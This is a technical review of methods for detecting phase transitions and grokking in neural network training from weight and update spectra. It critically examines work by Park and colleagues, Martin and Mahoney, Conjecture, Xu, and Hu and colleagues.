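The loss in this model shows no sign of the transition at update 61. It is proportional to the squared distance between student and teacher, which shrinks by 2% at every update when the step size is 0.01. By update 61, the loss has fallen to about 30% of its starting value. The largest eigenvalue also changes smoothly through the transition. Although nothing about the learning changes at update 61, the gap between this eigenvalue and the edge of the bulk is zero before then and grows slowly afterwards.

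The timing also depends on the noise. If σ is 3 instead of 1, the eigenvalue emerges at about update 125 instead of 61, although the student approaches the same teacher at the same rate. An outlier therefore appears when a signal becomes strong enough to stand out from the remaining randomness, which may not be when the network learned it. If weight decay shrinks the random part of a layer while the loss preserves a useful pattern, an eigenvalue could also leave the bulk without the pattern getting stronger. In grokking, where weight decay often removes what the network no longer needs, this would be hard to distinguish from the growth of a new circuit.

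### Step size and starting variance

Park and colleagues also mapped training setups by step size and the inverse of σ, based on the spectrum after a single update. They took the names of the map's regions from magnetism.

In the disordered phase, steps are too small to make the signal visible after one update. With half as many outputs as inputs and σ = 1, this phase covers step sizes below 0.46. The eigenvalue can still emerge later, at the critical time. In the ferromagnetic phase, with steps between this boundary and 1, the first update produces an outlier that points toward the signal. A step of 1 would make the linear student match the teacher after one update.

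Larger steps overshoot the teacher's weights, and Park and colleagues call this regime paramagnetic. The weights oscillate around the teacher's for steps between 1 and 2 and diverge beyond 2. An aligned outlier may appear here after the first update, but its overlap with the signal declines as training continues. A second disordered region appears when the steps and the starting variance are both large, because the overshoot leaves much of the noise with its sign reversed. The ferromagnetic region also narrows as the starting variance grows, since the critical step size approaches 1.

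The simulations matched this theory closely. With 100 outputs and 200 inputs, the largest eigenvalue followed the edge of the bulk for small steps and the predicted outlier for larger ones. As the matrices grew from 128 to 1,024 outputs, the overlap moved closer to the theoretical curve. A standard test for phase transitions, which locates the point where curves for different matrix sizes cross, gave the predicted critical step size.

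Park and colleagues then relaxed the assumptions. With nonlinear outputs, they could calculate the boundaries only for the first update, but after 75 updates these boundaries still separated the regions well. With limited training data, the bulk changes shape and the signal is harder to see. When there were only as many examples as inputs, the outlier appeared only within a range of step sizes and merged back into the bulk at larger ones. An eigenvalue that rejoins the bulk therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network has lost what it learned, since the noise may have grown.

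In their most realistic test, Park and colleagues used about 20,000 photographs of faces and trained networks to estimate each person's age. One network had a single hidden layer of 256 units and another had three hidden layers, and each was trained for 300 epochs. The final test error was low only in a central region of the map, roughly as the theory suggests.

They also compared the leading singular vectors of the first layer between seeds, this time taking several together. Runs in the central region came to share a group of directions during training, while the overlap in the disordered region stayed at chance level.

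When the steps were somewhat too large, runs also agreed on their leading directions, but these were close to the principal components of the photographs. Park and colleagues explain this by assuming that the error signal is effectively random at these step sizes. The updates then carry no information about age, but each is still a multiple of an input image, so their covariance has the same shape as that of the images.

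These results support the map as a guide to training setups, but the evidence for individual moments in training is weaker. The formula for the critical time applies to the linear model, and the theory for deeper networks covers only the first layer. Park and colleagues also leave for future work adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's updates separately and are used to train most language models.

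### Heavy tails and the phases of finished networks

BBP theory assumes that a few outliers stand apart from a clean bulk, but many trained networks don't look like that. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney drew attention to this in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where they sorted weight spectra into "5+1" phases.

In the random-like phase, the spectrum fits the Marchenko-Pastur law. In the bleeding-out phase, some eigenvalues lie just past the edge of the bulk, and in the bulk+spikes phase, some are clear outliers, as in BBP theory. In the bulk-decay phase, the edge blurs into a tail. In the heavy-tailed phase, there is no edge, because the number of eigenvalues above a given size falls only as a power of that size. In the extra phase, rank collapse, a large share of eigenvalues are at or near zero.

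Martin and Mahoney interpreted the progression toward heavy tails as a sign that training increasingly regularises the network without being explicitly set up to do so. They produced all the phases by retraining one small network with different batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update). Because this experiment compares finished networks trained under different settings, it can't show that a single network moves from one phase to the next during training, or that its abilities change when it does.

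Some networks also appear not to have heavy tails. Nishikawa and colleagues cite earlier tests that rejected the heavy-tailed hypothesis for three small image networks, and they got the same result when they repeated the test on the fully connected layers of the largest one. Where heavy tails occur, they may come partly from noise. Park and colleagues sketch a mechanism in which random jitter along flat directions of the loss produces a power-law tail by itself, though they describe the derivation as highly heuristic.

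Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracks spectra within single training runs. Conjecture, an AI safety company, analysed Pythia language models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. The individual weights were initially Gaussian. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the distribution developed a sharper peak and longer tails within the first few thousand of about 140,000 steps. The weights that produce queries, keys and values in attention shifted similarly around step 20,000. The attention output weights stayed mostly Gaussian throughout.

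The distribution of individual weights can change without an eigenvalue leaving the bulk, because the Marchenko-Pastur law still holds when the weights have moderately long tails. But the singular values changed too. In the feed-forward layers, they roughly followed a power law by the first checkpoint and changed little afterwards, so they can't mark abilities that the model acquires later. The query, key and value weights were more promising, because some layers continued to develop large outliers late in training. The layers that did so varied with the size of the model, and Conjecture didn't connect the outliers to any particular ability.

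Conjecture also listed the tokens most associated with each of the top 30 singular vectors and compared them with the lists at the end of training. The match improved late and fastest near the end, long after the spectrum had taken its final shape. This is consistent with the rule that outliers appear before their directions are accurate. Conjecture raises another possible explanation, that the model's representations drift, so an early direction could have been accurate for the model at the time.

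A different set of phases is defined by the loss landscape, the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters. In *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) trained about 2,500 networks, with 11,000 to 900 million parameters, to cover all five phases of an earlier classification. They varied the amount of data relative to model size, which they call load, and the noisiness of training, which they call temperature. The collection includes image classifiers, 264 small language models and networks that solve a physics equation.

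The phases are defined by the loss and by comparing networks trained with different seeds, not by weight spectra. A network is underfitted if its training loss is high and its minimum is sharp (the loss rises steeply around it). It is undersized if a barrier of high loss separates it from a network trained with another seed. Networks that are both form a separate phase. The remaining networks, which have low training loss and no such barrier, are generalising if two seeds give similar outputs and overfitted if they don't.

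Several of these measurements need two trained networks, so the phases describe a training setup and can't show when an event happens within one run. The collection could still help with that, because it contains more than 60,000 checkpoints with performance scores. Researchers could use these to test whether eigenvalues leave the bulk at the same time as behaviour changes, across far more networks than any study in this area has used.

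### Choosing where the bulk ends

Computing the edge of the bulk from the Marchenko-Pastur law requires the variance of the random part, which is unknown in a trained layer. The variance of all the weights includes the signal's contribution, so using it would set the edge too high. Researchers therefore estimate the noise variance from the bulk.

Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) takes the eigenvalues in the middle of the spectrum and finds the noise level at which the law best predicts their positions. Gaussian broadening replaces each eigenvalue with a small bell curve, adds the curves to get a smooth density, and fits the law to that density. For BEMA, their threshold also includes a margin for Tracy-Widom scatter. At their 10% false-alarm rate, the margin is about 0.01 in the 1,024 by 256 example, so BEMA would narrowly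 miss the signal of strength 0.75, whose eigenvalue is 2.257.

They applied both methods to three kinds of image network, trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. On the digits, the methods found similar numbers of outliers, such as 51 and 47 in one layer with 1,024 singular values. On CIFAR-10, the spectra fitted the law less well and the methods sometimes disagreed more. In the same layer trained on CIFAR-10, BEMA found 226 outliers and Gaussian broadening found 260.

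Nishikawa and colleagues compared the two thresholds by using the overlap formula to estimate how close the retained singular vectors were to the true signal. The two methods scored almost the same. After the researchers deleted everything below the threshold in all layers of one network, it classified 76.3% of test images correctly with either method.

The choice of method therefore hardly matters for compressing a finished network, but it could matter a great deal for detecting a transition. The score wasn't designed to measure this. It weights each outlier by its distance from the threshold, so it gives almost no weight to eigenvalues that have only just emerged, which are the ones that would give early warning. The number of outliers could appear to jump by 34 during training only because the researcher switched methods, or because the fit became worse as the weights changed.

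The score relies on the same assumptions as the thresholds. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem assumes that the number of signals stays fixed as the matrix grows. When more than a fifth of a layer's singular values are outliers, this assumption describes the layer poorly, and the overlaps calculated from the formula may be wrong too.

### Weights that are not independent

The most serious problem is the assumption that the noise entries are independent. Every update changes many weights together, so even the part of a trained layer unrelated to the task may have correlated entries.

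Suppose that in the 1,024 by 256 layer each neuron has an exact copy, and the weights are otherwise random. Every weight still has variance 1/1024, but the layer now has only 512 independent rows, so c is effectively 0.5 and the bulk extends to 2.91 instead of 2.25. About 18 of the 256 eigenvalues would lie above the old edge, and a researcher who applied the usual formula would report them as signals, although no combination of inputs is special in this layer. Weaker correlations between neurons widen the bulk in the same way. If they build up gradually during training, eigenvalues will cross the edge given by the usual formula one after another, even if no new circuit has formed.

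A single very large weight causes a different error. On its own, a weight of size 1 is a rank-one matrix of strength 1, whose patterns u and v each contain a single neuron or input. In the example, it would be 32 times the typical size and would produce an eigenvalue near 2.5, the same as the signal spread over all the weights. Any weight more than about 23 times the typical size would pass the threshold.

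Randomly shuffling the entries of W distinguishes the two cases, because it preserves their sizes but destroys any pattern in their arrangement. An outlier that disappears after shuffling came from the arrangement, while one that survives comes from a few oversized entries. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses surviving outliers as a warning sign, and reports that they appeared just as test accuracy collapsed in a network trained long after it had grokked. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* calls them correlation traps. Since these outliers accompany the loss of an ability, researchers can't take an outlier as a sign of learning without checking where it comes from.

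Shuffling doesn't expose the 18 false signals from the duplicated neurons, because it breaks up the copies and the bulk of the shuffled matrix ends at 2.25 again. A better comparison for trained weights might be a second network trained on the same inputs with random labels. Its weights would pick up correlations from the inputs and the training algorithm but nothing about the real task, so an outlier found only in the original network would be more likely to belong to a circuit. Testing whether the network relies on that outlier's direction would still require an ablation.

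## The spectrum of recent parameter updates before grokking

Recent parameter updates contain only what is changing, unlike the weights themselves. In a series of papers from 2026, Yongzhong Xu tracks the spectrum of these updates during training and reports that one of its gaps shrinks sharply before a network groks.

### From updates to a gap

The method works as follows:

1. Save the parameters at regular intervals and subtract each checkpoint from the next. Each difference counts as one update, though in Xu's experiments it often covers 100 or 200 training steps.
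2. Take the last W updates and compute the table of their inner products, the rolling-window Gram matrix.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues and take their square roots. These are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest.
4. Divide each singular value by the next. The spectral edge is the position where this ratio is largest, and the ratio there is the edge ratio.
5. Add the newest update, drop the oldest and repeat. Over the run, track the edge ratio and the gap g₂₃ = σ₂² − σ₃², which is the difference between the second and third eigenvalues.

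Suppose four updates have singular values 10, 6, 4 and 3. The ratios of consecutive values are 1.67, 1.5 and 1.33. The first ratio is the largest, so the edge lies after the first position and the edge ratio is 1.67. The gap g₂₃ is 36 − 16 = 20.

Locating the edge takes more judgement than this example suggests. In small models, the last few singular values can be close to zero, and two tiny values may have a large ratio. In Xu's example, the ninth and tenth singular values are 0.28 and 0.14, and their ratio of 2 would put the edge near the end of the list. In the theory paper, Xu therefore multiplies each ratio by that singular value's share of the total. This puts the edge at the first position in 9 of 12 grokking runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the plain ratio. For language models, Xu mostly picks the ratio that correlates best with the validation loss (the loss on held-out text). That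 ratio is one position below the largest one.

### Noise would pass the noise test

The BBP threshold is the lowest strength at which a signal can stand out from random noise. Xu puts it at ν(p(W − 1))^(1/4) for W updates with p entries each, where every entry has independent noise of standard deviation ν. The update vectors for Xu's two language models have about 160 million entries, and the window holds ten of them. The smallest of the ten singular values was always between 8 and 63 times the threshold. Xu concludes that all ten directions are signal, so the threshold does not distinguish between them. The gap to watch would then be within the signal, between a few dominant directions and the weaker ones.

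But pure noise would pass this test too. A random update with p entries has length about ν√p, and random updates in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. All ten singular values would therefore be close to ν√p, which is (p/(W − 1))^(1/4), or about 65, times the threshold. None of the ratios in Xu's table exceeds that. The test mistakenly compares the threshold, which applies to the strength of a hidden signal, with an observed singular value, which also includes the noise. In the earlier 1,024 by 256 layer, the threshold was 0.71, while noise alone produced singular values up to 1.5. Xu's worked value of 1.3 for the threshold is also wrong, since the paper's own formula gives about 0.0000034.

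Comparing the ratios between neighbouring values with those expected from noise gives better evidence of structure. If the updates were independent noise of constant size, the ten singular values would be nearly equal, and Xu estimates that the largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues would rarely exceed 1.0006. The singular-value ratios that Xu tracks in the two language models peaked at 1.79 and 1.12.

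This rules out only the simplest kind of noise. Two perpendicular random updates with lengths 2 and 1 have singular values of 2 and 1, so a change in step size alone can produce a ratio of 2. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026), Xu also found that the eigenvalues below the edge varied hundreds of times more than they would under independent noise, and attributed this to the optimiser's rescaling of each parameter's updates. That paper treats the directions below the edge as noise, while the theory paper treats them as weaker signal. Neither paper includes a test that could distinguish structured noise from weak signal.

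### Thirty-six runs on modular arithmetic

The main experiment appears in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026). Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 parameters on six operations modulo 97, using half of each table as training data. Each operation had runs with a weight decay of 1 and runs with none, with three seeds for each setting. With weight decay, the network grokked a + b, a − b, ab and a² + b² in every seed, after 2,000 to 3,700 steps. It didn't grok a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Xu built the Gram matrix from the attention weights only, which have 131,072 entries, and counted how often g₂₃ fell sharply:

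| Operations | Weight decay | Runs | Runs in which g₂₃ fell | Mean factor of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four that grok | 1 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| The same four | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The two that don't grok | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The same two | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.1 |

In the 12 grokking runs, g₂₃ fell by a factor of 15 to 110. In one addition run, it went from 14.7 early in training to 0.63 when the network grokked at step 3,100.

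*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports the same mean and a nearly identical range, but gives the window as 10 updates instead of 20. Changing the window changes the singular values, so the close agreement suggests that both papers describe the same analysis and that one gives the wrong window length.

The size of the fall also depends on when it is measured. In the curvature paper (the one with the 10-update window), Xu divides the early peak of g₂₃ by its value at the grokking step. Runs that never grok have no such step, and the paper's table leaves their entries blank. The functional-modes paper, the source of the table above, gives factors for the controls. It describes them as early values divided by values after grokking, so the endpoint is unclear for runs that didn't grok. The endpoint matters because g₂₃ has more time to fall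 in a longer run.

### Parentheses and commands

Xu repeated the measurement on two tasks from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026). In the Dyck task, a transformer with about 150,000 parameters is trained on only 50 strings of 24 parentheses to predict how deeply nested each position is. In SCAN, a transformer ten times larger is trained on 2,048 examples to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

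All six runs with weight decay (three seeds per task) grokked, and none of the six without it did. In the grokking runs, g₂₃ fell by factors of 48, 47 and 4.5 on Dyck and of 50, 31 and 50 on SCAN. It also fell in the runs without weight decay, but Xu describes that decline as gradual and gives no figures for it.

These networks grokked after only a few checkpoints, so Xu used short windows of five updates for SCAN and three for Dyck. Three updates have only three singular values, so on Dyck g₂₃ compares the last two. In the early-warning paper, Xu saved the Dyck weights every 200 steps. If the same spacing applies here, three updates cover 600 steps, which is as long as the fastest Dyck run trained before grokking. A separate value "at grokking" would then have to include updates made after the network grokked.

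In the same runs, the gap between the two largest singular values of the weights themselves opened instead of closing. Xu measured this gap in an attention query matrix by dividing the largest singular value by the second largest. The ratio was between 1.02 and 1.19 when the networks grokked. By the end of training, it had risen to between 1,756 and 3,187 on Dyck and to between 6 and 12 on SCAN. Most of this growth came after grokking, so it can't serve as a warning that grokking is about to happen.

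Xu counts both changes as support for the theory, which links an opening gap to a new ability and a closing gap to the instability that precedes it. Because the theory allows either change, it needs to specify beforehand which gap in which matrix will open or close. Otherwise, almost any change in a spectrum would fit.

### Where the 1,700-step lead comes from

In the language-model paper, Xu writes that this spectral geometry predicts grokking 600 to 1,700 steps ahead on modular arithmetic, Dyck and SCAN. The 1,700 figure matches one addition run in the curvature paper, in which a gap began to shrink at step 1,400 and test accuracy passed 90% at step 3,100. Xu calls both that gap and the gap in the spectrum of updates g₂₃, but the one in the curvature paper is between the second and third singular values of an attention matrix at individual checkpoints.

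After this gap began to shrink, the two largest singular values of the matrix became nearly equal at step 1,700, and one of them was dominant by step 2,800. Xu reports the same order of events in all 12 grokking runs, with a typical lead of about 1,000 steps, but gives a step-by-step timeline only for this run. The timeline doesn't include a rule for deciding when a gap has begun to shrink.

Another statistic, the commutator defect, leads grokking by 600 to 1,600 steps. To compute it, Xu starts from a checkpoint and takes a gradient step on batch A, then one on batch B. Xu then returns to the checkpoint, takes the steps in the opposite order, and measures the distance between the two results relative to the step lengths. The order makes no difference if the gradient is the same everywhere nearby, so a large defect indicates a strongly curved loss surface. The defect can't be computed from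 the weights alone because it requires extra gradient computations.

The commutator defect has an explicit alarm rule, which requires it to exceed both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. Xu introduced the rule for modular arithmetic and kept it for Dyck and SCAN, which makes it a fairer test than a threshold chosen afterwards. The alarm came before grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that did. But the defect also grew 30- to 50-fold on the two modular operations that never grokked, well past the rule's tenfold threshold.

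The time between the alarm and grokking was longest when training was slowest. At the lowest learning rate on modular arithmetic, the alarm went off within the first 5% of the roughly 136,000 steps before grokking, so it gave very little indication of when the network would generalise.

The factors reported for the update spectrum itself compare an early peak with the value at grokking, so they don't show how long before grokking the fall began. Any estimate of that timing would be coarse anyway, because ten updates saved 100 steps apart cover 1,000 steps, a third of the time these networks took to grok.

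Xu tracked another spectral statistic, the share of variance in the leading principal component of all checkpoints so far. It began to fall before grokking on Dyck and modular arithmetic but fell after grokking on SCAN, so it gives no consistent warning.

### Grokking or weight decay

Of the 24 controls in the table, 18 had no weight decay. Weight decay acts on every parameter, so it could change the spectrum of updates whether or not the network groks. In the theory paper's larger count, which also includes Dyck, SCAN and networks trained on several operations at once, all 24 runs with weight decay grokked, but only 1 of the 24 without it did. All the controls in that count lack weight decay, so the comparison can't separate the effect of weight decay from that of grokking.

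The edge ratio suggests that weight decay does affect the spectrum. In the curvature paper, Xu measured the ratio before grokking on the four operations that networks can grok. It averaged 1.40 with weight decay and 2.83 without, and the one-standard-deviation ranges didn't overlap. (The theory paper gives 2.58 for the controls.)

Xu's explanation is that pure memorisation produces updates that point in similar directions, while a network building a circuit spreads its updates over more directions. That may be right, but weight decay acted on one group from the first step and not on the other, so it could also have caused the difference. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a similar result with the same ambiguity. When Xu trained networks on three operations at once, the leading component accounted for 70 to 80% of the movement away from the starting weights in networks trained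 without weight decay, and 50 to 55% in those trained with it.

The six runs with weight decay on operations that don't grok are therefore the most useful controls. In five of them, g₂₃ didn't fall sharply, which suggests that weight decay alone isn't enough to cause the fall. If all 18 runs with weight decay were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But different seeds of the same operation tend to behave alike, so the comparison is closer to four operations against two. Two operations picked at random from the six would be the two that don't grok once in 15 times.

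Varying the strength of weight decay wouldn't resolve this. When Xu lowered it from 1 to 0.1 in the multi-task experiments, the average grokking time for addition, in networks that also learned multiplication, rose from about 13,000 to 98,000 steps. At this learning rate, weight decay also takes longer to shrink an unused weight, about 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, so a later fall in g₂₃ would fit either explanation. A more informative experiment would keep weight decay fixed and change the amount of training data, so that the same operation groks in some runs and not in others.

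### A gap that shrinks with the updates

Because g₂₃ is an absolute quantity, it also falls when all the updates get smaller. Halving every update halves the singular values and cuts g₂₃ to a quarter. Shrinking every update by a factor of 6.3, without changing its direction, would therefore produce a 40-fold fall.

The earlier example shows three different ways for g₂₃ to fall from 20 to about 0.5:

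| What changes | σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ | g₂₃ | σ₁/σ₂ | σ₂/σ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10, 6, 4 | 20 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| All updates shrink equally | 1.58, 0.95, 0.63 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Only the weaker directions shrink | 10, 0.95, 0.63 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| The second and third become equal | 10, 5.05, 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Xu interprets the fall differently in different papers. In the theory paper, it means that the updates collapse onto a single direction, as in the third row. In the curvature paper, it means that the second and third directions become hard to tell apart, as in the last row. In the functional-modes paper, Xu writes that the two leading directions are separating from the rest, which would normally make g₂₃ grow if the overall size of the updates stayed the same.

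Dividing g₂₃ by the sum of the eigenvalues would remove the effect of update size, since the ratio stays the same when all updates shrink by the same factor. Xu's comparisons of grokking runs with controls report only the absolute gap, so it is unclear whether a normalised gap would fall too. The position of the edge doesn't help much, because it ended at the first position in 9 of the 12 grokking runs but is also there at the starting point of the example.

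Smaller updates could be a consequence of grokking. Once a network fits the data with small weights, those weights may change little, while a network that hasn't reached such a solution may continue to drift. This would explain why the operations that don't grok show no fall despite the weight decay. In that case, a plot of update length might work as well as the spectrum, and it should be the baseline for any claim about g₂₃.

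### False alarms and the odd control run

Many thresholds between a factor of 2 and a factor of 15 would separate the modular-arithmetic groups in hindsight. Xu doesn't report choosing a threshold for g₂₃ before the runs. A threshold of 5 would have missed the Dyck run whose factor was 4.5.

One fall in 24 controls gives a false alarm rate of 4%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends to 21%. For the six controls with weight decay, the rate is 17% and the interval extends to 64%.

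A live monitor would probably do worse because it would have to check every new window and couldn't compare its values with those at a grokking step that hasn't happened yet. The gradual decline in the Dyck and SCAN controls suggests that g₂₃ may eventually cross a fixed threshold during a long training run even if the network never groks.

Xu's papers give conflicting accounts of an important case, the one control in which g₂₃ fell. In the theory paper, it is a run on a² + b² without weight decay that grokked late. The curvature paper also places it among the runs without weight decay and dates its grokking to step 41,700, but reports in the same paragraph that g₂₃ never dropped below 13 without weight decay. In the functional-modes paper, the event at step 41,700 happens on an operation that doesn't grok, and the table lists it among the runs with weight decay.

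If the network grokked without weight decay and its g₂₃ fell, this run is a thirteenth success and would be the best single piece of evidence that the statistic tracks grokking rather than weight decay. If the network had weight decay and never grokked, the run is a false alarm among the only controls that can distinguish between these two explanations.

The averages in the table are not conclusive. The six runs with weight decay that didn't grok have a mean factor of 1.5. A single fall by a factor of 15, the smallest seen in the grokking runs, would raise that mean to at least 2.5 even if the other five runs contributed nothing, so none of the six had a fall that large.

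### Language models that don't grok

In the language-model paper, Xu applied the method to two larger transformers. Xu trained the smaller one, which has 51 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Training ran for 10,000 steps with four seeds, and Xu saved the model every 200 steps, so a window of ten updates covers 2,000 steps.

In all four seeds, the ratio σ₂/σ₃ rose from about 1.2 to a peak between 1.58 and 1.91, stayed high for a while and fell below 1.2 at around step 7,500. Between 70 and 80% of the improvement in validation loss came while the ratio was rising, and the loss levelled off at about the time the ratio dropped. The spectrum therefore changed as learning slowed down, but nothing like grokking happened in these runs, so they can't show that the spectrum predicts a new ability.

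Xu also compared the ratio with the length of the average update in the window. Each correlated more strongly with the validation loss in two of the four seeds. Because the ratio had no consistent advantage over this simpler measure, these results don't yet show that the spectrum is useful here.

Xu followed the larger model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, through a change of training data at step 17,800. Of all the quantities compared, σ₂/σ₃ had the weakest correlation with the validation loss (0.21). Xu used σ₃/σ₄ instead because it had the strongest (0.87). Picking the best of several candidates and then reporting its correlation makes the result look stronger than it is, unless the same choice also works on new runs.

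The ratio σ₃/σ₄ dropped within a few hundred steps of the change in data, and Xu presents this as detection without supervision. But the learning rate schedule changed at the same point, from a gradual decline to a constant value. This would have affected the updates even if the data had stayed the same.

Whether the spectrum leads or follows the loss depends on the window length. In the TinyStories model, the ratio trailed the validation loss by one checkpoint with a window of 10 updates and led it by four checkpoints with a window of 25, though the correlation at 25 was only 0.15. GPT-2 showed a similar reversal between windows of 10 and 30 updates. Xu attributes this to longer windows including more of the training history.

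The way the windows are dated offers another explanation. Xu's definition dates a window by its first update, so a window of 25 updates includes training that happens after its date. If the comparison used these dates, longer windows would appear to lead by more because they include more later training. In a live run, the value wouldn't be available until after the window's last update. In the theory paper, Xu finds that changes in the loss come about five windows before changes in the edge ratio for the TinyStories model, and describes the Gram matrix as a lagged summary of training.

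To reduce the method's computational requirements, Xu also compressed each update to 100 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves lengths and angles. In the TinyStories model, this changed σ₂/σ₃ by 7.4% on average. An error of that size would be tolerable there but could obscure changes in GPT-2, where the ratio of interest varied only between about 1.00 and 1.12.

### What the theory proves

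Some of the theory is standard theorems. One gives the exact rate at which an eigenvalue changes as the window slides. Another explains why two eigenvalues of a changing symmetric matrix usually come close and then separate without crossing. The Davis-Kahan theorem limits how far a group of leading directions can turn while a large gap separates their eigenvalues from the rest. These results hold for any sequence of updates, including random ones, so they can't show by themselves that a gap is related to an ability.

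The connection to learning needs further assumptions. For much of it, Xu assumes that the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient commutes with the loss's curvature matrix, meaning that the order in which they are applied doesn't matter. If the gradient is also about equally strong along the main directions of curvature, a direction's strength in the updates is proportional to one over the square root of its curvature. A gap among the curvatures then produces a gap among the singular values.

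The optimiser Muon violates the assumption about order, but training with it still produced a gap, at a different position than with AdamW. Xu leaves open how gaps form in such cases.

Even under these assumptions, an opening gap improves the validation loss only if moving along the new direction lowers the loss on both the training and the validation data. A researcher can't determine this from the spectrum and has to compute gradients on held-out data.

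Xu's own tests of the equations gave mixed results. The equation for the gap includes a damping term, which should make large gaps tend to shrink. In GPT-2, the correlation between the size of the gap and its rate of change was slightly positive, at 0.08. Xu calls this inconclusive because other terms in the equation could hide the effect, and separating them would require measuring curvature.

Another test evaluated a formula that predicts how much each direction in the updates contributes to the change in validation loss. The formula multiplies the gradients along a direction by a factor for how stable that direction is. With a window of ten updates, including this factor reduced the correlation between predicted and actual contributions from 0.76 to 0.21. With 30 updates, it raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.75. Xu explains that short windows don't contain enough data to estimate stability.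 But most of the results on grokking come from short windows.

### One author's evidence

Xu is the sole author of all six papers, so none of this evidence is independent. Some of the agreement between the papers may come from reusing the same runs. Xu presents the fall of g₂₃ in the two-layer transformer as a replication of an earlier result on the weights of a one-layer transformer. But the tables for the two results give the same grokking steps for all three addition seeds (3,100, 3,000 and 2,500), which would be surprising if the networks had different architectures.

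Checking the main claims would take little compute. Xu has released the code and estimates that reproducing the whole curvature paper takes about nine hours on a single Apple computer. Another group could rerun the 36 networks, find out what happened at step 41,700 and plot a normalised gap next to the length of the updates.

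## Dividing training into stages from curves of summary statistics

Xu tracks one gap or ratio at a time and looks for a sudden change. Other researchers divide a whole run into stages by applying a fixed procedure to curves of summary statistics. One procedure fits a statistical model to simple properties of the weights, and another finds the points where an estimate of the network's complexity stops rising or falling. The stages are most useful if they recur with other seeds and the loss curve doesn't already show them.

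### Fourteen statistics and a hidden Markov model

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, studied why some seeds learn faster than others. For each task they trained 40 networks that differed only in seed, and computed 14 statistics at every checkpoint. Nine describe the distribution of the weights and biases: two norms (measures of overall size), their ratio, and the mean, median and variance of the weights and of the biases. The other five describe the weight matrices: the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), the largest singular value, the ratio of these two, and the mean and variance of all the singular values. Only the two statistics that use the trace depend on the order of the hidden units, so the other twelve can be compared across runs without aligning the units first.

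Within each run, they rescaled every statistic to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted a hidden Markov model. This model assumes that a run is in one of a few unobserved states at each checkpoint. Each state has its own typical values for the statistics, and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. For example, if one state has a typical rescaled weight norm of 1 and another of −1, a run with rescaled norms of 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, −0.8 and −1.1 probably spent three checkpoints in the first state and two in the second. The fitting algorithm, Baum-Welch, repeatedly estimates which state each checkpoint belongs to, then updates the typical values and transition probabilities to match.

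A model with more states can always fit its training runs at least as well, so the fit to those runs can't determine how many states to use. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the runs and chose the number of states with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on them. The BIC is k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted values in the model, n is the number of observations and L is the probability the model gives to the data. Adding a state therefore lowers the BIC only if 2 ln L rises by more than ln n for each fitted value added.

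The model can still divide a smooth curve under this rule. Suppose a single statistic rises in a straight line over 100 checkpoints. Splitting the line at the midpoint halves the standard deviation within each state, which raises ln L by about 69. The change of state lowers ln L by about 5, so the second term of the BIC falls by about 129. The second state adds five fitted values, which raise the first term by only 23. Two states therefore score better than one, although nothing happened at the midpoint.

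Something similar may have happened when Hu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Learning was smooth, but the model fitted to the summary statistics still divided training into several states, and all 40 runs passed through them in the same order. Both norms rose at every change of state. A boundary between states can therefore recur in every seed without marking an abrupt change.

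### Training maps and detours

A training map shows the states as points and the transitions between them as arrows. For each arrow, Hu and colleagues listed the three statistics that most influenced the probability of the new state and how much their typical values changed.

The modular addition experiment repeated Nanda and colleagues' setup. All runs started in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3. Of three example runs, the quickest went directly from state 1 to state 3, another went through state 2, and the slowest went through states 5 and 2. In the first step of the quickest route, the weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations, compared with either 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower routes. A moderate fall just after memorisation was therefore associated with the earliest generalisation.

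The map doesn't separate memorisation from the random start, because state 1 contains both. Its boundaries show when the weight statistics changed, but the network's behaviour may have changed at other times.

Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and if spending more time in it goes with slower learning. They tested the second condition with a linear regression relating the share of checkpoints in each state to the time at which validation accuracy passed a threshold. On modular addition, states 2 and 5 were detours, and the regression explained 98% of the variation in timing. It explained 96% on a task where the network must discover which 3 of 40 input bits matter.

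Those percentages are less impressive than they look. If a network enters state 3 when it generalises, its share of time in the earlier states is the time it took to generalise divided by the length of the run, so the regression would recover the timing almost automatically. Hu and colleagues also say they are not forecasting, since the shares come from the whole run. Because the shares add up to one, more time in one state means less in another, so the sign of a state's coefficient depends partly on the baseline.

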